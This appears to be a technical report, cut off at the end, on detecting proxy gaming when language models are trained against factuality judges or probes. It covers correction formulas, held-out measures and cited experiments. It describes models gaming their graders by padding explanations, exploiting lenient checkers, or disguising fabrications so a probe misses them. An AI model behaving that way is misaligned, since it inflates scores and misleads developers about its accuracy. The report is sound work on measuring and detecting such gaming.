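# Measuring proxy gaming when a model is optimised against a judge or a probe for factuality

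## Fabrication rates, judges, probes and what it means to game them

Factuality training adjusts a language model so that it makes fewer false statements. Such statements are easy to reproduce. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers usually call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations, and this report uses "fabrications" to mean the same thing.

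People cannot check the thousands of answers that a training run produces, so developers automate the checking with a judge or a probe. A judge is a language model or fact-checking pipeline that reads the text and labels what it finds. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is fabricated. Training then pushes the model towards answers that score well, and the score nearly always improves. A better score alone does not show that the model has become more factual, because the model was trained to raise that score.

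### Claims and fabrication rates

A claim is one checkable statement of fact extracted from a model's answer. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims: the city, the year and the prizes. Counting claims makes sense because a long answer usually contains both true and false ones, which a single verdict on the whole answer would hide.

The fabrication rate is the share of a model's claims that are false or made up. Most papers report its complement, factual precision. If an answer makes T claims and the evidence supports S of them, precision is S/T and the fabrication rate is 1 − S/T, so an answer with 16 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 80% and a fabrication rate of 20%. This is the *measured* rate, obtained with an instrument. Nobody directly observes the *true* rate, which is the share of claims that are in fact false or made up.

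Some of the gap between the two comes from how claims are counted. *FactCorrector* (2026) counts a claim as supported only if at least one passage in the knowledge source clearly backs it, so true but obscure facts are counted with inventions. The method of averaging also changes the rate. Suppose one answer makes a single true claim and another makes 50 claims, 10 of them false. The average of the two answers' rates is 10%, but the rate over all 51 claims is nearly 20%. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) gave answers with no claims a precision of zero, so a refusal scored as badly as an answer in which everything was wrong. Other conventions drop refusals from the count, which lets a model improve its rate by refusing more, so a fabrication rate means little unless the number of claims is reported with it.

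### How a judge reaches its verdict

Judge pipelines for long answers mostly follow the same sequence, which starts with a language model extracting the claims. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) prompts the model to split a sentence wherever its parts could deserve different labels, and to keep dates, quantities and negations intact. VeriScore, a widely used pipeline, extracts only verifiable claims, which excludes advice and opinion. FActScore, an older pipeline, works on biographies.

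The pipeline then turns each claim into a search query and collects the results. VeriScore, as Amatya and colleagues ran it, checks each claim against ten web search results. A language model compares the claim with this evidence and labels it, typically as "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". Finally, the pipeline averages the labels, which requires a choice about how to count "not enough information". Many pipelines count it the same as "contradicted". For short questions with a known answer, the judge simply compares the reply with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

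*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original VeriScore takes about two minutes per answer. This was too slow for a training loop, so the team rebuilt it to run in under five seconds.

### How a probe reaches its verdict

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe, the simplest kind of probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a learned constant, and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. In symbols, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is the constant, and σ is the function that converts the sum into a probability.

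Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, show how to build a probe. They wrote a large set of prompts designed to draw out names, dates, citations and court cases, and had the target model answer them. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each of these entities in the answers and labelled it supported or not. They counted "insufficient information" as fabricated. They recorded the target model's activations on those answers, at a layer about 95% of the way through the network, and fitted the probe to predict the labels. Choosing the layer is partly trial and error. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) reports that, among probes fitted at every layer of several models to detect statements that a source document does not support, accuracy peaked in the middle to late layers.

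An error is often confined to a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token.

The probe gives each entity a score, and calculating a fabrication rate requires a threshold above which an entity counts as fabricated. A lower threshold catches more fabrications but also flags more true entities. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, meaning that it scored a random fabricated entity higher than a random true one 87% of the time. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 10% of true entities, it caught about 65% of fabricated ones. Anyone comparing a model before and after training has to fix the threshold in advance, because choosing it afterwards can produce almost any result.

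A judge bases its verdict on the text and whatever evidence the search returned, with no information about the model that wrote the text. Vaguer wording, or claims about topics the web barely covers, can therefore change the verdict without any change in what the model represents. A probe uses no search results and instead measures a trace of what the model represents while it processes the statement. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) even treats the probe's output as the model's "belief". Under that interpretation, a probe could flag a claim that the model represents as doubtful even if no web page mentions it, but would miss a falsehood that the model represents as true.

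"Belief" may be too strong a word for what these probes detect. Obeso and colleagues also ran their probes on text that *other* models had written, and the AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. They concluded that the probes mostly pick up features of factuality common to all the models, which suggests that much of the signal is in the text rather than in the private knowledge of the model that wrote it. The probes also detect fewer kinds of fabrication than a claim-level judge because they flag individual entities, and a sentence can connect two real people through an event that never happened without containing a single invented entity to flag.

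The labels used to train a probe usually come from a judge. If the judge systematically mislabels some kind of claim, the probe learns the mistake.

### How a score becomes a training signal

A training signal is a score that determines which of a model's outputs become more likely. The judge or probe that produces the score is the trained-against measure, and a judge or probe not used in training is a held-out measure. Developers commonly apply the signal in three ways.

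In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a judge or probe scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Chen and colleagues, at Meta, used an algorithm called GRPO, which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5, the first gets +0.2, the last gets −0.2, and the middle two get 0, so they don't affect the weights. Precision alone would score an answer with one safe fact as highly as an answer with fifty correct ones, so their reward was S/(T+1), plus a weighted log(1+S) for detail, plus a bonus when a language model preferred the answer to one from the starting model. The cycle repeats many times, so the cost of scoring matters. Prasad and colleagues, who used probes as the reward for a Gemma model, estimated that the probes cost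 roughly a ninetieth as much as their judge.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses answers scored before training. Chen and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt, scored them with VeriScore and paired a more precise answer with a less precise one. Training then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. They kept a pair only if precision differed by more than 0.1 and length by no more than about a tenth, because the more factual answer tends to be shorter and the model would otherwise have learned to write shorter answers. This left about 3,700 pairs. The judge doesn't score the model's new answers during training, but any errors it made in choosing the pairs still affect what the model learns.

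Best-of-n selection does not require changing the model's weights. The model writes n answers, the judge or probe scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. (Developers also fine-tune on the winners, as Chen and colleagues did with the best of ten.) The original model could have written any of these answers, so how far selection can go wrong depends on how rare the misleading ones are. A larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but also more likely to contain one that the judge or probe overrates. Suppose one answer in a hundred earns an undeserved top score. A batch of four contains such an answer about 4% of the time, and a batch of a hundred about 63% of the time.

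### Two meanings of gaming

Researchers call exploiting such mistakes reward hacking, overoptimisation or proxy gaming, though they do not all mean the same thing by these terms. The proxy is the score that stands in for the real goal.

Under the strict definition of gaming, the proxy goes up while true quality goes down. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a proxy as hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another and the true goal ranks them the other way round. For example, suppose a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms, whereas the owner would prefer the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every possible probabilistic behaviour is allowed, the only pairs of rewards that escape this definition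 are trivial ones, in which one reward is constant. Almost every proxy is therefore hackable, and the practical question is whether a given training run did any hacking. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) applies the idea to observed behaviour that raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses the starting model as the baseline, so hacking has occurred when optimising a reasonable proxy leaves true reward lower than it was at the start.

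The wider definition requires only that the proxy reward rise more than the true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that an exploit can raise the score and leave quality unchanged, which the strict test would miss. Wahi therefore measures how much the gap between proxy and true reward has grown from the base model, the model before training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) also counts cases where quality plateaus rather than falls.

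The wider definition of proxy gaming is the useful one for factuality training. It counts as gaming any gain on the measure trained against that exceeds the gain in what it was meant to measure. Suppose the measured fabrication rate falls from 30% to 15% while the true rate falls from 30% to 24%. The strict definition would not count this as gaming, because the model did improve. But 9 of the 15 points of measured improvement are not real, and a developer who published the 15-point figure would mislead everyone who relied on it. Gaming depends on how much the gap between the measured and true rates grows during training, so a judge that overestimates the rate by five points both before and after training does not overstate the change.

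The definition also covers cases in which the model has found no loophole. "Gaming" is a harsh word for these, but the published number would be just as wrong. Suppose a judge's score equals the truth plus random noise. Selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score, so the true value rises less than the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that if the noise is independent and normally distributed, the real share of the gain is the variance of the truth divided by the combined variance of truth and noise. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

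Whether an answer counts as gaming also depends on what the measure was meant to measure. In early experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he is an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. If the claims are true, the low fabrication rate is accurate, but the answer still games the larger goal of giving a useful reply, and fact-checking won't reveal this.

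### The overoptimisation curve

The best-known measurement of this effect is about human preferences rather than facts. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model against its scores. Asking people again at every stage costs too much, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to supply the preference labels instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimised language models against the proxies alone, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n. They then scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

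The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it for a while, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the early gain and β reflects how fast it erodes. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they checked it at n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. The usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had much the same effect as stopping early.

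Rafailov and colleagues later found the same hump in DPO-style training, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold model, so doing without a separate reward model does not remove the problem. But the hump is not inevitable, because, as Wahi notes, a proxy that is wrong by a constant amount still ranks every answer correctly, and optimising against it does no harm. The gold standard in the earlier experiments was also itself a model, from the same family as the proxies.

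### Training on one reward model, testing on another

Gao and colleagues could draw their curve because they had a second score that was not used in training. A few months earlier, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had used a less demanding version of the same idea in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised language models against the first and scored them with the second. The two scores agreed closely early in training. Later they diverged, with the second always lower, and larger reward models were more robust than small ones.

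Lecture 9 of Nathan Lambert's course distinguishes overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, from over-optimisation, where the higher score carries over to new examples but still fails to track the goal. Testing on new prompts exposes overfitting, but an evaluator needs a new way of measuring factuality to detect over-optimisation.

Bai and colleagues called their test inconclusive because two reward models trained on halves of one dataset may share the same blind spots. If they do, both scores rise together and the test misses the gaming. A judge and a probe look like a better pair, since the judge reads text and the probe reads activations. How much better depends largely on where the probe's training labels came from. If they came from the judge that also supplied the reward, agreement between the two is weak evidence that factual accuracy improved.

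## How grading errors distort a before-and-after comparison

Judges and probes make mistakes, and training can change how often they make them. A fall in the measured fabrication rate may therefore come from fewer fabrications, a change in grading errors, or both. Simple algebra can separate the two effects, but only if we know how often the judge or probe errs on the model before and after training.

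### What a single instrument reads

An instrument can miss a fabricated claim or flag a true one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of fabricated claims that it flags, and its false-positive rate, f, is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and 400 of them are fabrications, so the true fabrication rate, p, is 0.40. A probe with s = 0.70 and f = 0.10 flags 280 of the 400 fabrications and 60 of the 600 true claims. That makes 340 flags, so the measured rate, m, is 34%. In general:

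m = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p

With these error rates, the measured fabrication rate would be 10% for a model that never fabricated and 70% for one that fabricated everything. The measured rate is correct only when the true rate p equals f/(1 − s + f), which is 25% here. It is too high when the true rate is below 25% and too low when the true rate is above 25%.

The example is realistic, since the best probes that Obeso and colleagues trained did about this well on long answers. But the Claude-based pipeline that labelled those answers also makes mistakes. When the team planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the pipeline caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. So the probes' error rates against the facts themselves are less certain.

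If s and f stay the same during training, f cancels out of the comparison:

Δm = (s − f)Δp

Δ is the value after training minus the value before. With s − f = 0.60, a true fall of ten points is measured as a fall of six, so constant errors make training look less effective than it was. They cannot make an improvement appear when nothing changed, and they cannot make a rise look like a fall as long as s is greater than f.

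A measured difference larger than the true one is therefore a sign that error rates differ between the two sets of outputs. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five automatic checkers with human labels on whether a source document supports a claim. In one set of question-answering data, 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's were unsupported according to the human labels, a gap of three percentage points. A checker called Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flagged 4.3% and 26.2%, a gap of almost 22 points. Even if it caught every unsupported claim from Llama, it wrongly flagged at least 23% of Llama's supported claims, compared with at most about 4% of GPT-4's.

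### When training changes the errors

Write p₀, s₀ and f₀ for the base model and p₁, s₁ and f₁ for the optimised model, the one that comes out of training. The reading after training is m₁ = f₁ + (s₁ − f₁)p₁. Replacing s₁ with s₀ + Δs and f₁ with f₀ + Δf, and then subtracting m₀, gives:

Δm = (s₀ − f₀)Δp + p₁Δs + (1 − p₁)Δf

The term (s₀ − f₀)Δp is real improvement, shrunk as before. The rest, p₁Δs + (1 − p₁)Δf, is measurement shift, the change in the reading caused by changes in the instrument's error rates. If s falls, the instrument misses more fabrications. If f falls, it wrongly flags fewer true claims, perhaps because the model now words them more plainly. Fewer false flags may be welcome, but they do not mean the model fabricates less.

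The weights p₁ and 1 − p₁ matter because most models make many more true claims than false ones. When 20% of claims are false, a one-point change in f moves the reading four times as far as a one-point change in s. A modest change in false alarms can therefore distort the comparison more than fabrications becoming harder to catch, though the latter is the more obvious concern with gaming.

The instrument's error rates are likely to change during training, because training favours whatever the instrument passes, including the kinds of fabrication it tends to miss. Godbole and Jia found that, on summaries and long answers, their checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims whose wording closely matched the source document. The checkers also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when the claims were heavily paraphrased. A model trained against such a checker could improve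 its score by copying more of the source's phrasing. That would lower both s and f, and both changes would reduce the measured rate.

### Three futures with the same reading

Suppose the probe from the example reads 34% before training and 28% afterwards. At least three quite different things could have happened (f stays at 0.10 throughout):

| What happened | True rate after | s after | Reading after | Real improvement | Measurement shift |
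|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fabricates less | 30% | 0.70 | 28% | −6.0 points | 0 |
| Its fabrications are harder to detect | 40% | 0.55 | 28% | 0 | −6.0 points |
| Some of each | 36% | 0.60 | 28% | −2.4 points | −3.6 points |

If the model fabricates less, the probe flags 210 fabrications and 70 true claims out of 1,000 claims. If its fabrications are merely harder to detect, the probe flags 220 and 60, and in the mixed case it flags 216 and 64. The developer sees only the total, which is 280 in all three cases. The probe would also read 28% if the model had become worse, with the true fabrication rate rising to 45% and s falling to 0.50.

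Grading more claims with the same probe would measure the 28% more precisely but would not identify its cause, because that one number depends on three unknowns (p₁, s₁ and f₁). The missing information has to come from outside the probe, either from people who check a sample of the optimised model's claims or, less directly, from a second instrument that makes different mistakes.

### Correcting a reading for known errors

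If s and f are known, the equation for m can be solved for p:

p̂ = (m − f)/(s − f)

The hat marks an estimate. The formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the same formula for estimating a model's failure rate from a judge's labels. In the example, it corrects the base model's reading of 34% to (0.34 − 0.10)/0.60 = 40%, which is the true rate. The corrected change is the difference between the corrected readings from before and after training.

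The correction works for the optimised model only with the error rates that apply *after* training. With these, it returns 30%, 40% and 36% for the three futures. With the old rates it returns 30% every time, and the developer announces a ten-point improvement that may be four points or none. The decomposition gives the size of the mistake:

error in p̂₁ = [p₁Δs + (1 − p₁)Δf]/(s₀ − f₀)

The correction enlarges any measurement shift along with the real change. In the mixed case, a 3.6-point shift in the reading becomes a six-point error in the corrected rate.

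The formula also fails when s = f, because the instrument is then as likely to flag a true claim as a false one (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*). It can also return impossible values. If the probe read 8% with an assumed f of 0.10, the corrected fabrication rate would be about −3%. A negative rate can arise by chance in a small sample, but it can also mean that f came from claims unlike the ones now being graded. Some evaluators replace negative rates with zero, which hides the sign that f may be wrong. Negative rates are most likely with optimised models, because successful training pushes the reading down towards f.

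### How certain the corrected rate is

In practice s and f are estimates too. Evaluators get them from a calibration set, a sample of claims that both people and the instrument have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to carry the uncertainty in that sample into the final result. Suppose the instrument has graded n claims, and the calibration set contains a fabrications and b true claims. Rewritten for fabrication rates (they work with accuracy), their variance formula is:

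Var(p̂) = [m(1 − m)/n + p̂²s(1 − s)/a + (1 − p̂)²f(1 − f)/b]/(s − f)²

The term with n accounts for random variation in which claims the instrument graded, and the terms with a and b account for uncertainty in s and f. Dividing by (s − f)² makes the estimate less certain when the instrument is weak, because s and f are then close together. An approximate 95% interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

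Suppose the reading of 34% comes from 1,000 claims, and s and f are estimated from 100 labelled fabrications and 100 labelled true claims. Treating the reading as the truth gives an interval of 34% ± 2.9 points, which excludes the true rate of 40%. Correcting the reading as though s and f were known exactly gives 40% ± 4.9 points, and including the uncertainty in s and f widens this to ± 9.7 points. Grading an unlimited number of further claims would only narrow the interval to about ± 8.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 human labels.

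Lee and colleagues refined the formula for small samples by adding one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each labelled group, making a similar adjustment to the reading, and slightly shifting the centre of the interval. They tested it by simulating a judge with the same error rates as the example probe, 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones. Over 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates, the refined interval contained the truth close to 95% of the time. The interval around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few true rates. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge how often people preferred each of six chatbots, and the correction reduced the bias for all six. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, much wider than most improvements a developer would hope to detect.

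When a condition is rare, a corrected estimate can depend heavily on a handful of labels. Edwards and colleagues corrected a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women had tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty came from the false-positive rate, which was based on 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive.

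The formula treats claims as independent, but claims in one answer tend to be right or wrong together. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole answers. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples whole scientific papers for a GPT-5.4 judge that compared pairs of items from different reviewers of the same paper. It draws 82 papers at random with replacement, draws new values of s and f to reflect the size of the calibration set, applies the correction, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the interval. Resampling does not remove the assumption that error rates are constant, which the paper lists as a limitation.

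### Reusing one model's error rates for another

Measuring s and f once, on the base model, and reusing them after training saves on human labels, which are expensive. Lee and colleagues show that this is legitimate even if the true rate differs between the calibration set and the claims under test, as long as the judge flags true claims at the same rate in both sets, and likewise for false claims. They note that answer length, style or the type of prompt could break this condition, and suggest estimating the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) treats a similar condition, that a calibration learned on one model's outputs stays unbiased on another's, as the "fundamental requirement" for relying on a judge's scores alone.

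Using the same error rates for both models also makes the result look more precise. Suppose the reading falls from 34% to 28%, with 1,000 claims graded for each model. If one calibration set of 100 fabrications and 100 true claims is used for both, the corrected change is −10 points ± 7.0. If each model has its own set of that size, and the error rates are the same in both sets, the change is −10 ± 13.5. This interval is almost twice as wide, even though it uses twice as many labels. The narrower interval is valid only if s and f did not change. If the reading fell only because fabrications became harder to detect, the true change would be zero, which the narrower interval excludes.

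Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this happening with real models. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, using the answer key to determine which answers were correct. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler set aside a third of the questions for calibration and imagined a developer who has labels for Qwen, the established model, but none for Gemma 3, the new one. A developer with labels only for the base model is in the same position.

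The table gives Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative number means that Gemma 3 appears worse.

| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw judge | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels only | Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | PPI++, each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | +13.7 |
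| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

In biology Gemma 3 was the better model, yet the correction based on Qwen's labels put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The main cause was that Mistral Large wrongly rejected about 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's. If we put Fiedler's error rates into the decomposition, with Qwen as "before" and Gemma 3 as "after", real improvement should lower the measured error rate by about 2 points, while the difference in the false-alarm rate f raises it by more than 18. The correction then widened the gap. Using the same s and f for both models divides the raw gap by s − f, which was 0.38 for Qwen, and so multiplies it by 2.6. A shared correction cannot change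 the sign of the gap when s − f is positive.

Pooling labels from both models would not fix this, because it would still apply one s and one f to both. Fiedler did not test a pooled correction, but from his numbers, the pooled s − f for Mistral Large in biology would lie between Gemma 3's 0.09 and Qwen's 0.38, so the corrected gap would be at least as wrong as the 33 points in the table.

Fiedler recommends reporting s − f (Youden's J) for each model, along with the difference between the two. In biology this would have revealed the problem, since the difference was −0.29 for one judge and −0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. In maths the intervals included zero, yet the shared correction still gave confidently negative answers for two models that were practically tied. J also misses changes that move s and f equally. If both rise by five points, J stays the same but the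 reading rises by five points. The engineering results come close to this case. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction turned a true lead of about one point into 21. Comparing s and f separately would have exposed the problem, because Mistral Large caught only 64% of Gemma 3's wrong answers against 80% of Qwen's.

A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large's grading put the two models' accuracies at 72% and 70%, when they were really 33% and 31%. The estimated gap was still almost exactly right because the two errors, each about 39 points, cancelled.

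Collecting labels for each model removes the systematic error, but the resulting estimate can be very imprecise. With Mistral Large in biology, the interval around the separately corrected gap ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of such labels. It subtracts the instrument's average error on the labelled sample from the instrument's reading. PPI++, the version in the table, also adjusts how much weight the instrument gets, so that when a judge is nearly useless the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples basic PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction, provided the labelled items are a random sample of those being evaluated. In Fiedler's tests, PPI++ estimates were close to the true gap in maths. In biology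 they got the direction right but overstated the gap, and three of the four intervals (two judges, each with two labelling budgets) missed the true value.

PPI can't reuse the base model's labels either. The example probe reads six points too low at a true rate of 40% but only two points too low at 30%, even though s and f are the same. Adding the base model's six-point correction to the later reading of 28% gives 34%, when the true rate is 30%. Fiedler also shows that adapting PPI++ to share labels between models without this bias makes it algebraically identical to the Rogan–Gladen correction, so it again depends on the error rates staying constant.

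Successful training makes the new labels harder to collect. An evaluator needs examples of fabrications to estimate s. If a model fabricates 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 claims contains only about ten. Godbole and Jia saw the effect when they measured a checker's error rates on one model and used them to correct its readings for five others. On one set of news summaries, the correction raised the average error in the estimated rates from 3.9 points to 15.3. When they calibrated on GPT-3.5, which had only 0.8% unsupported claims, the average error reached 65.6 points. They advise against calibrating on the model with the lowest error rate, but an evaluator can only measure how often an instrument misses an optimised model's fabrications by using that model's own claims.

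## What it means when the judge and the probe report different changes

Labelling an optimised model's claims by hand is slow and expensive, so an evaluator may first try a second instrument that was not used in training. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, recommends scoring everything twice, once with the checker used in training and once with a panel of checkers kept out of training. For factuality, a developer can train against either a judge or a probe and hold back the other for evaluation.

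Take the probe that read 34% before training and 28% afterwards. Suppose the developer trained against it and held back a judge with s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, and that training left the judge's error rates unchanged. The base model's true fabrication rate is 40%, so the judge reads 36% from fabrications plus 6% from false alarms, or 42%. Its reading after training depends on what happened:

| What happened | True rate after | Probe reads | Judge reads | Corrected fall, probe | Corrected fall, judge | Overstatement |
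|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model fabricates less | 30% | 28% | 34% | 10 points | 10 points | 0 |
| Its fabrications are harder for the probe to detect | 40% | 28% | 42% | 10 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Some of each | 36% | 28% | 38.8% | 10 points | 4 points | 6 points |

The probe's reading is the same in every row, but the judge's is not.

### Overstatement

The corrected falls come from applying the Rogan–Gladen correction to each reading, using the error rates from before training. The overstatement is the corrected fall on the trained-against measure minus the corrected fall on the held-out measure. It estimates how much of the apparent improvement is not real. If the model had got worse, with a true rate of 45%, the judge's reading would be 46% and the overstatement would be 15 points, more than the apparent improvement.

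Using the base model's error rates for the optimised model is normally a mistake, but here it is deliberate, because the aim is to detect when those rates no longer hold. Correcting with the probe's true new error rates would make the two corrected falls match in every row, which would hide any change in the probe's errors.

Subtracting the judge's corrected fall from the probe's removes the real change in fabrication, because that change affects both equally. The result is the distortion that training introduced into the probe's reading, minus any distortion it introduced into the judge's. The overstatement therefore equals the exaggeration in the probe's reading only if the judge's error rates stayed the same. If training also made the judge more lenient, the overstatement is smaller than that exaggeration.

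The six-point overstatement can also arise by chance. Suppose both instruments grade the same 1,000 claims from each model, their errors are independent, and each instrument's error rates come from 100 labelled fabrications and 100 labelled true claims. The 95% interval around the overstatement is then about ±6.7 points, which just includes zero.

### Why raw changes mislead

Comparing the uncorrected readings can mislead, because the judge and the probe register different fractions of a real change. The judge's s − f is 0.80 and the probe's is 0.60, so when the model's fabrication rate falls by 10 points, the judge's reading falls by 8 points and the probe's by 6, even with no gaming. If the developer had trained against the judge instead, the raw comparison would look like two points of gaming.

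Raw changes can hide gaming too. If the true rate fell to 32.5% and the probe's sensitivity dropped to about 0.65, both readings would fall by six points. After correction, the fall is 10 points for the probe and 7.5 for the judge, so the probe overstates the gain by 2.5 points.

Percentage changes are also unreliable. When the true rate falls by 25%, from 40% to 30%, the probe's reading falls by only 18% and the judge's by only 19%, because false alarms inflate the readings both before and after training.

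### Common patterns

The table below gives the most likely meaning of four patterns in the corrected changes, along with other possible causes. Some of these explanations depend on whether the judge or the probe supplied the training signal.

| Pattern | What it suggests | Other causes if the probe was the training signal | Other causes if the judge was the training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fall equally | The model fabricates less | The probe learned the judge's mistakes, and the model exploits them; the model makes fewer claims | The judge misses more fabrications, and a probe fitted to its labels misses the same ones; the model makes fewer claims |
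| Only the trained-against measure falls | Proxy gaming | The probe drifted, with no disguised fabrications | The model corrected errors it had been sure of, which the probe never flagged; the probe drifted and hides a real fall |
| The held-out measure falls more | Real improvement, with no sign of gaming | The judge is more lenient towards the new wording; the model corrected errors it had been sure of | The model mostly dropped claims it doubted; the probe drifted and now flags less |
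| Both fall, but human labels do not | Gaming that fooled both instruments | Too few human labels; people count different things as fabricated | Too few human labels; the model makes fewer true but obscure claims, which both instruments used to flag |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found something close to a fall on the trained-against measure alone, although they used judges for both measures. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, rewarding it for each checklist item that a training judge considered satisfied. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same checklists but did not contribute to the reward. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward rose steeply, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off.

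Every 25 training steps, they calculated the share of items newly credited to the model, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not trend upwards. Counting only new credit is a sensible refinement because it leaves out credit the training judge was already giving, rightly or wrongly.

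But the panel can be wrong too, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out that it shares some of the training judges' failings. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task with exact answers. The model had to explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, citing the features that decided the outcome. A program worked out the right features for all 124,416 possible requests. The team then trained the 4-billion-parameter model against various flawed checkers, while the exact checker scored every output.

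One flawed checker tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision and did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The flawed checker's score ended at 0.940, while the exact score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another flawed checker did not distinguish between related features, yet training against it raised the exact score to 0.844 and 0.806 in two runs, compared with 0.838 and 0.905 from training on the exact score itself. A flawed measure therefore does not always lead to gaming. The exact score fell when the flaw rewarded something the model could easily do more of, in this case citing features.

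Human labels also have limits, so they may not settle a disagreement between the judge and the probe. With 200 hand-labelled claims per model, the estimate of a true fall from 40% to 30% has a 95% interval of about ±9 points, so hand-labelling could easily miss the fall. People also disagree with each other. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, two team members independently labelled 300 claims and agreed on only 78% of them.

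### A probe can drift without being gamed

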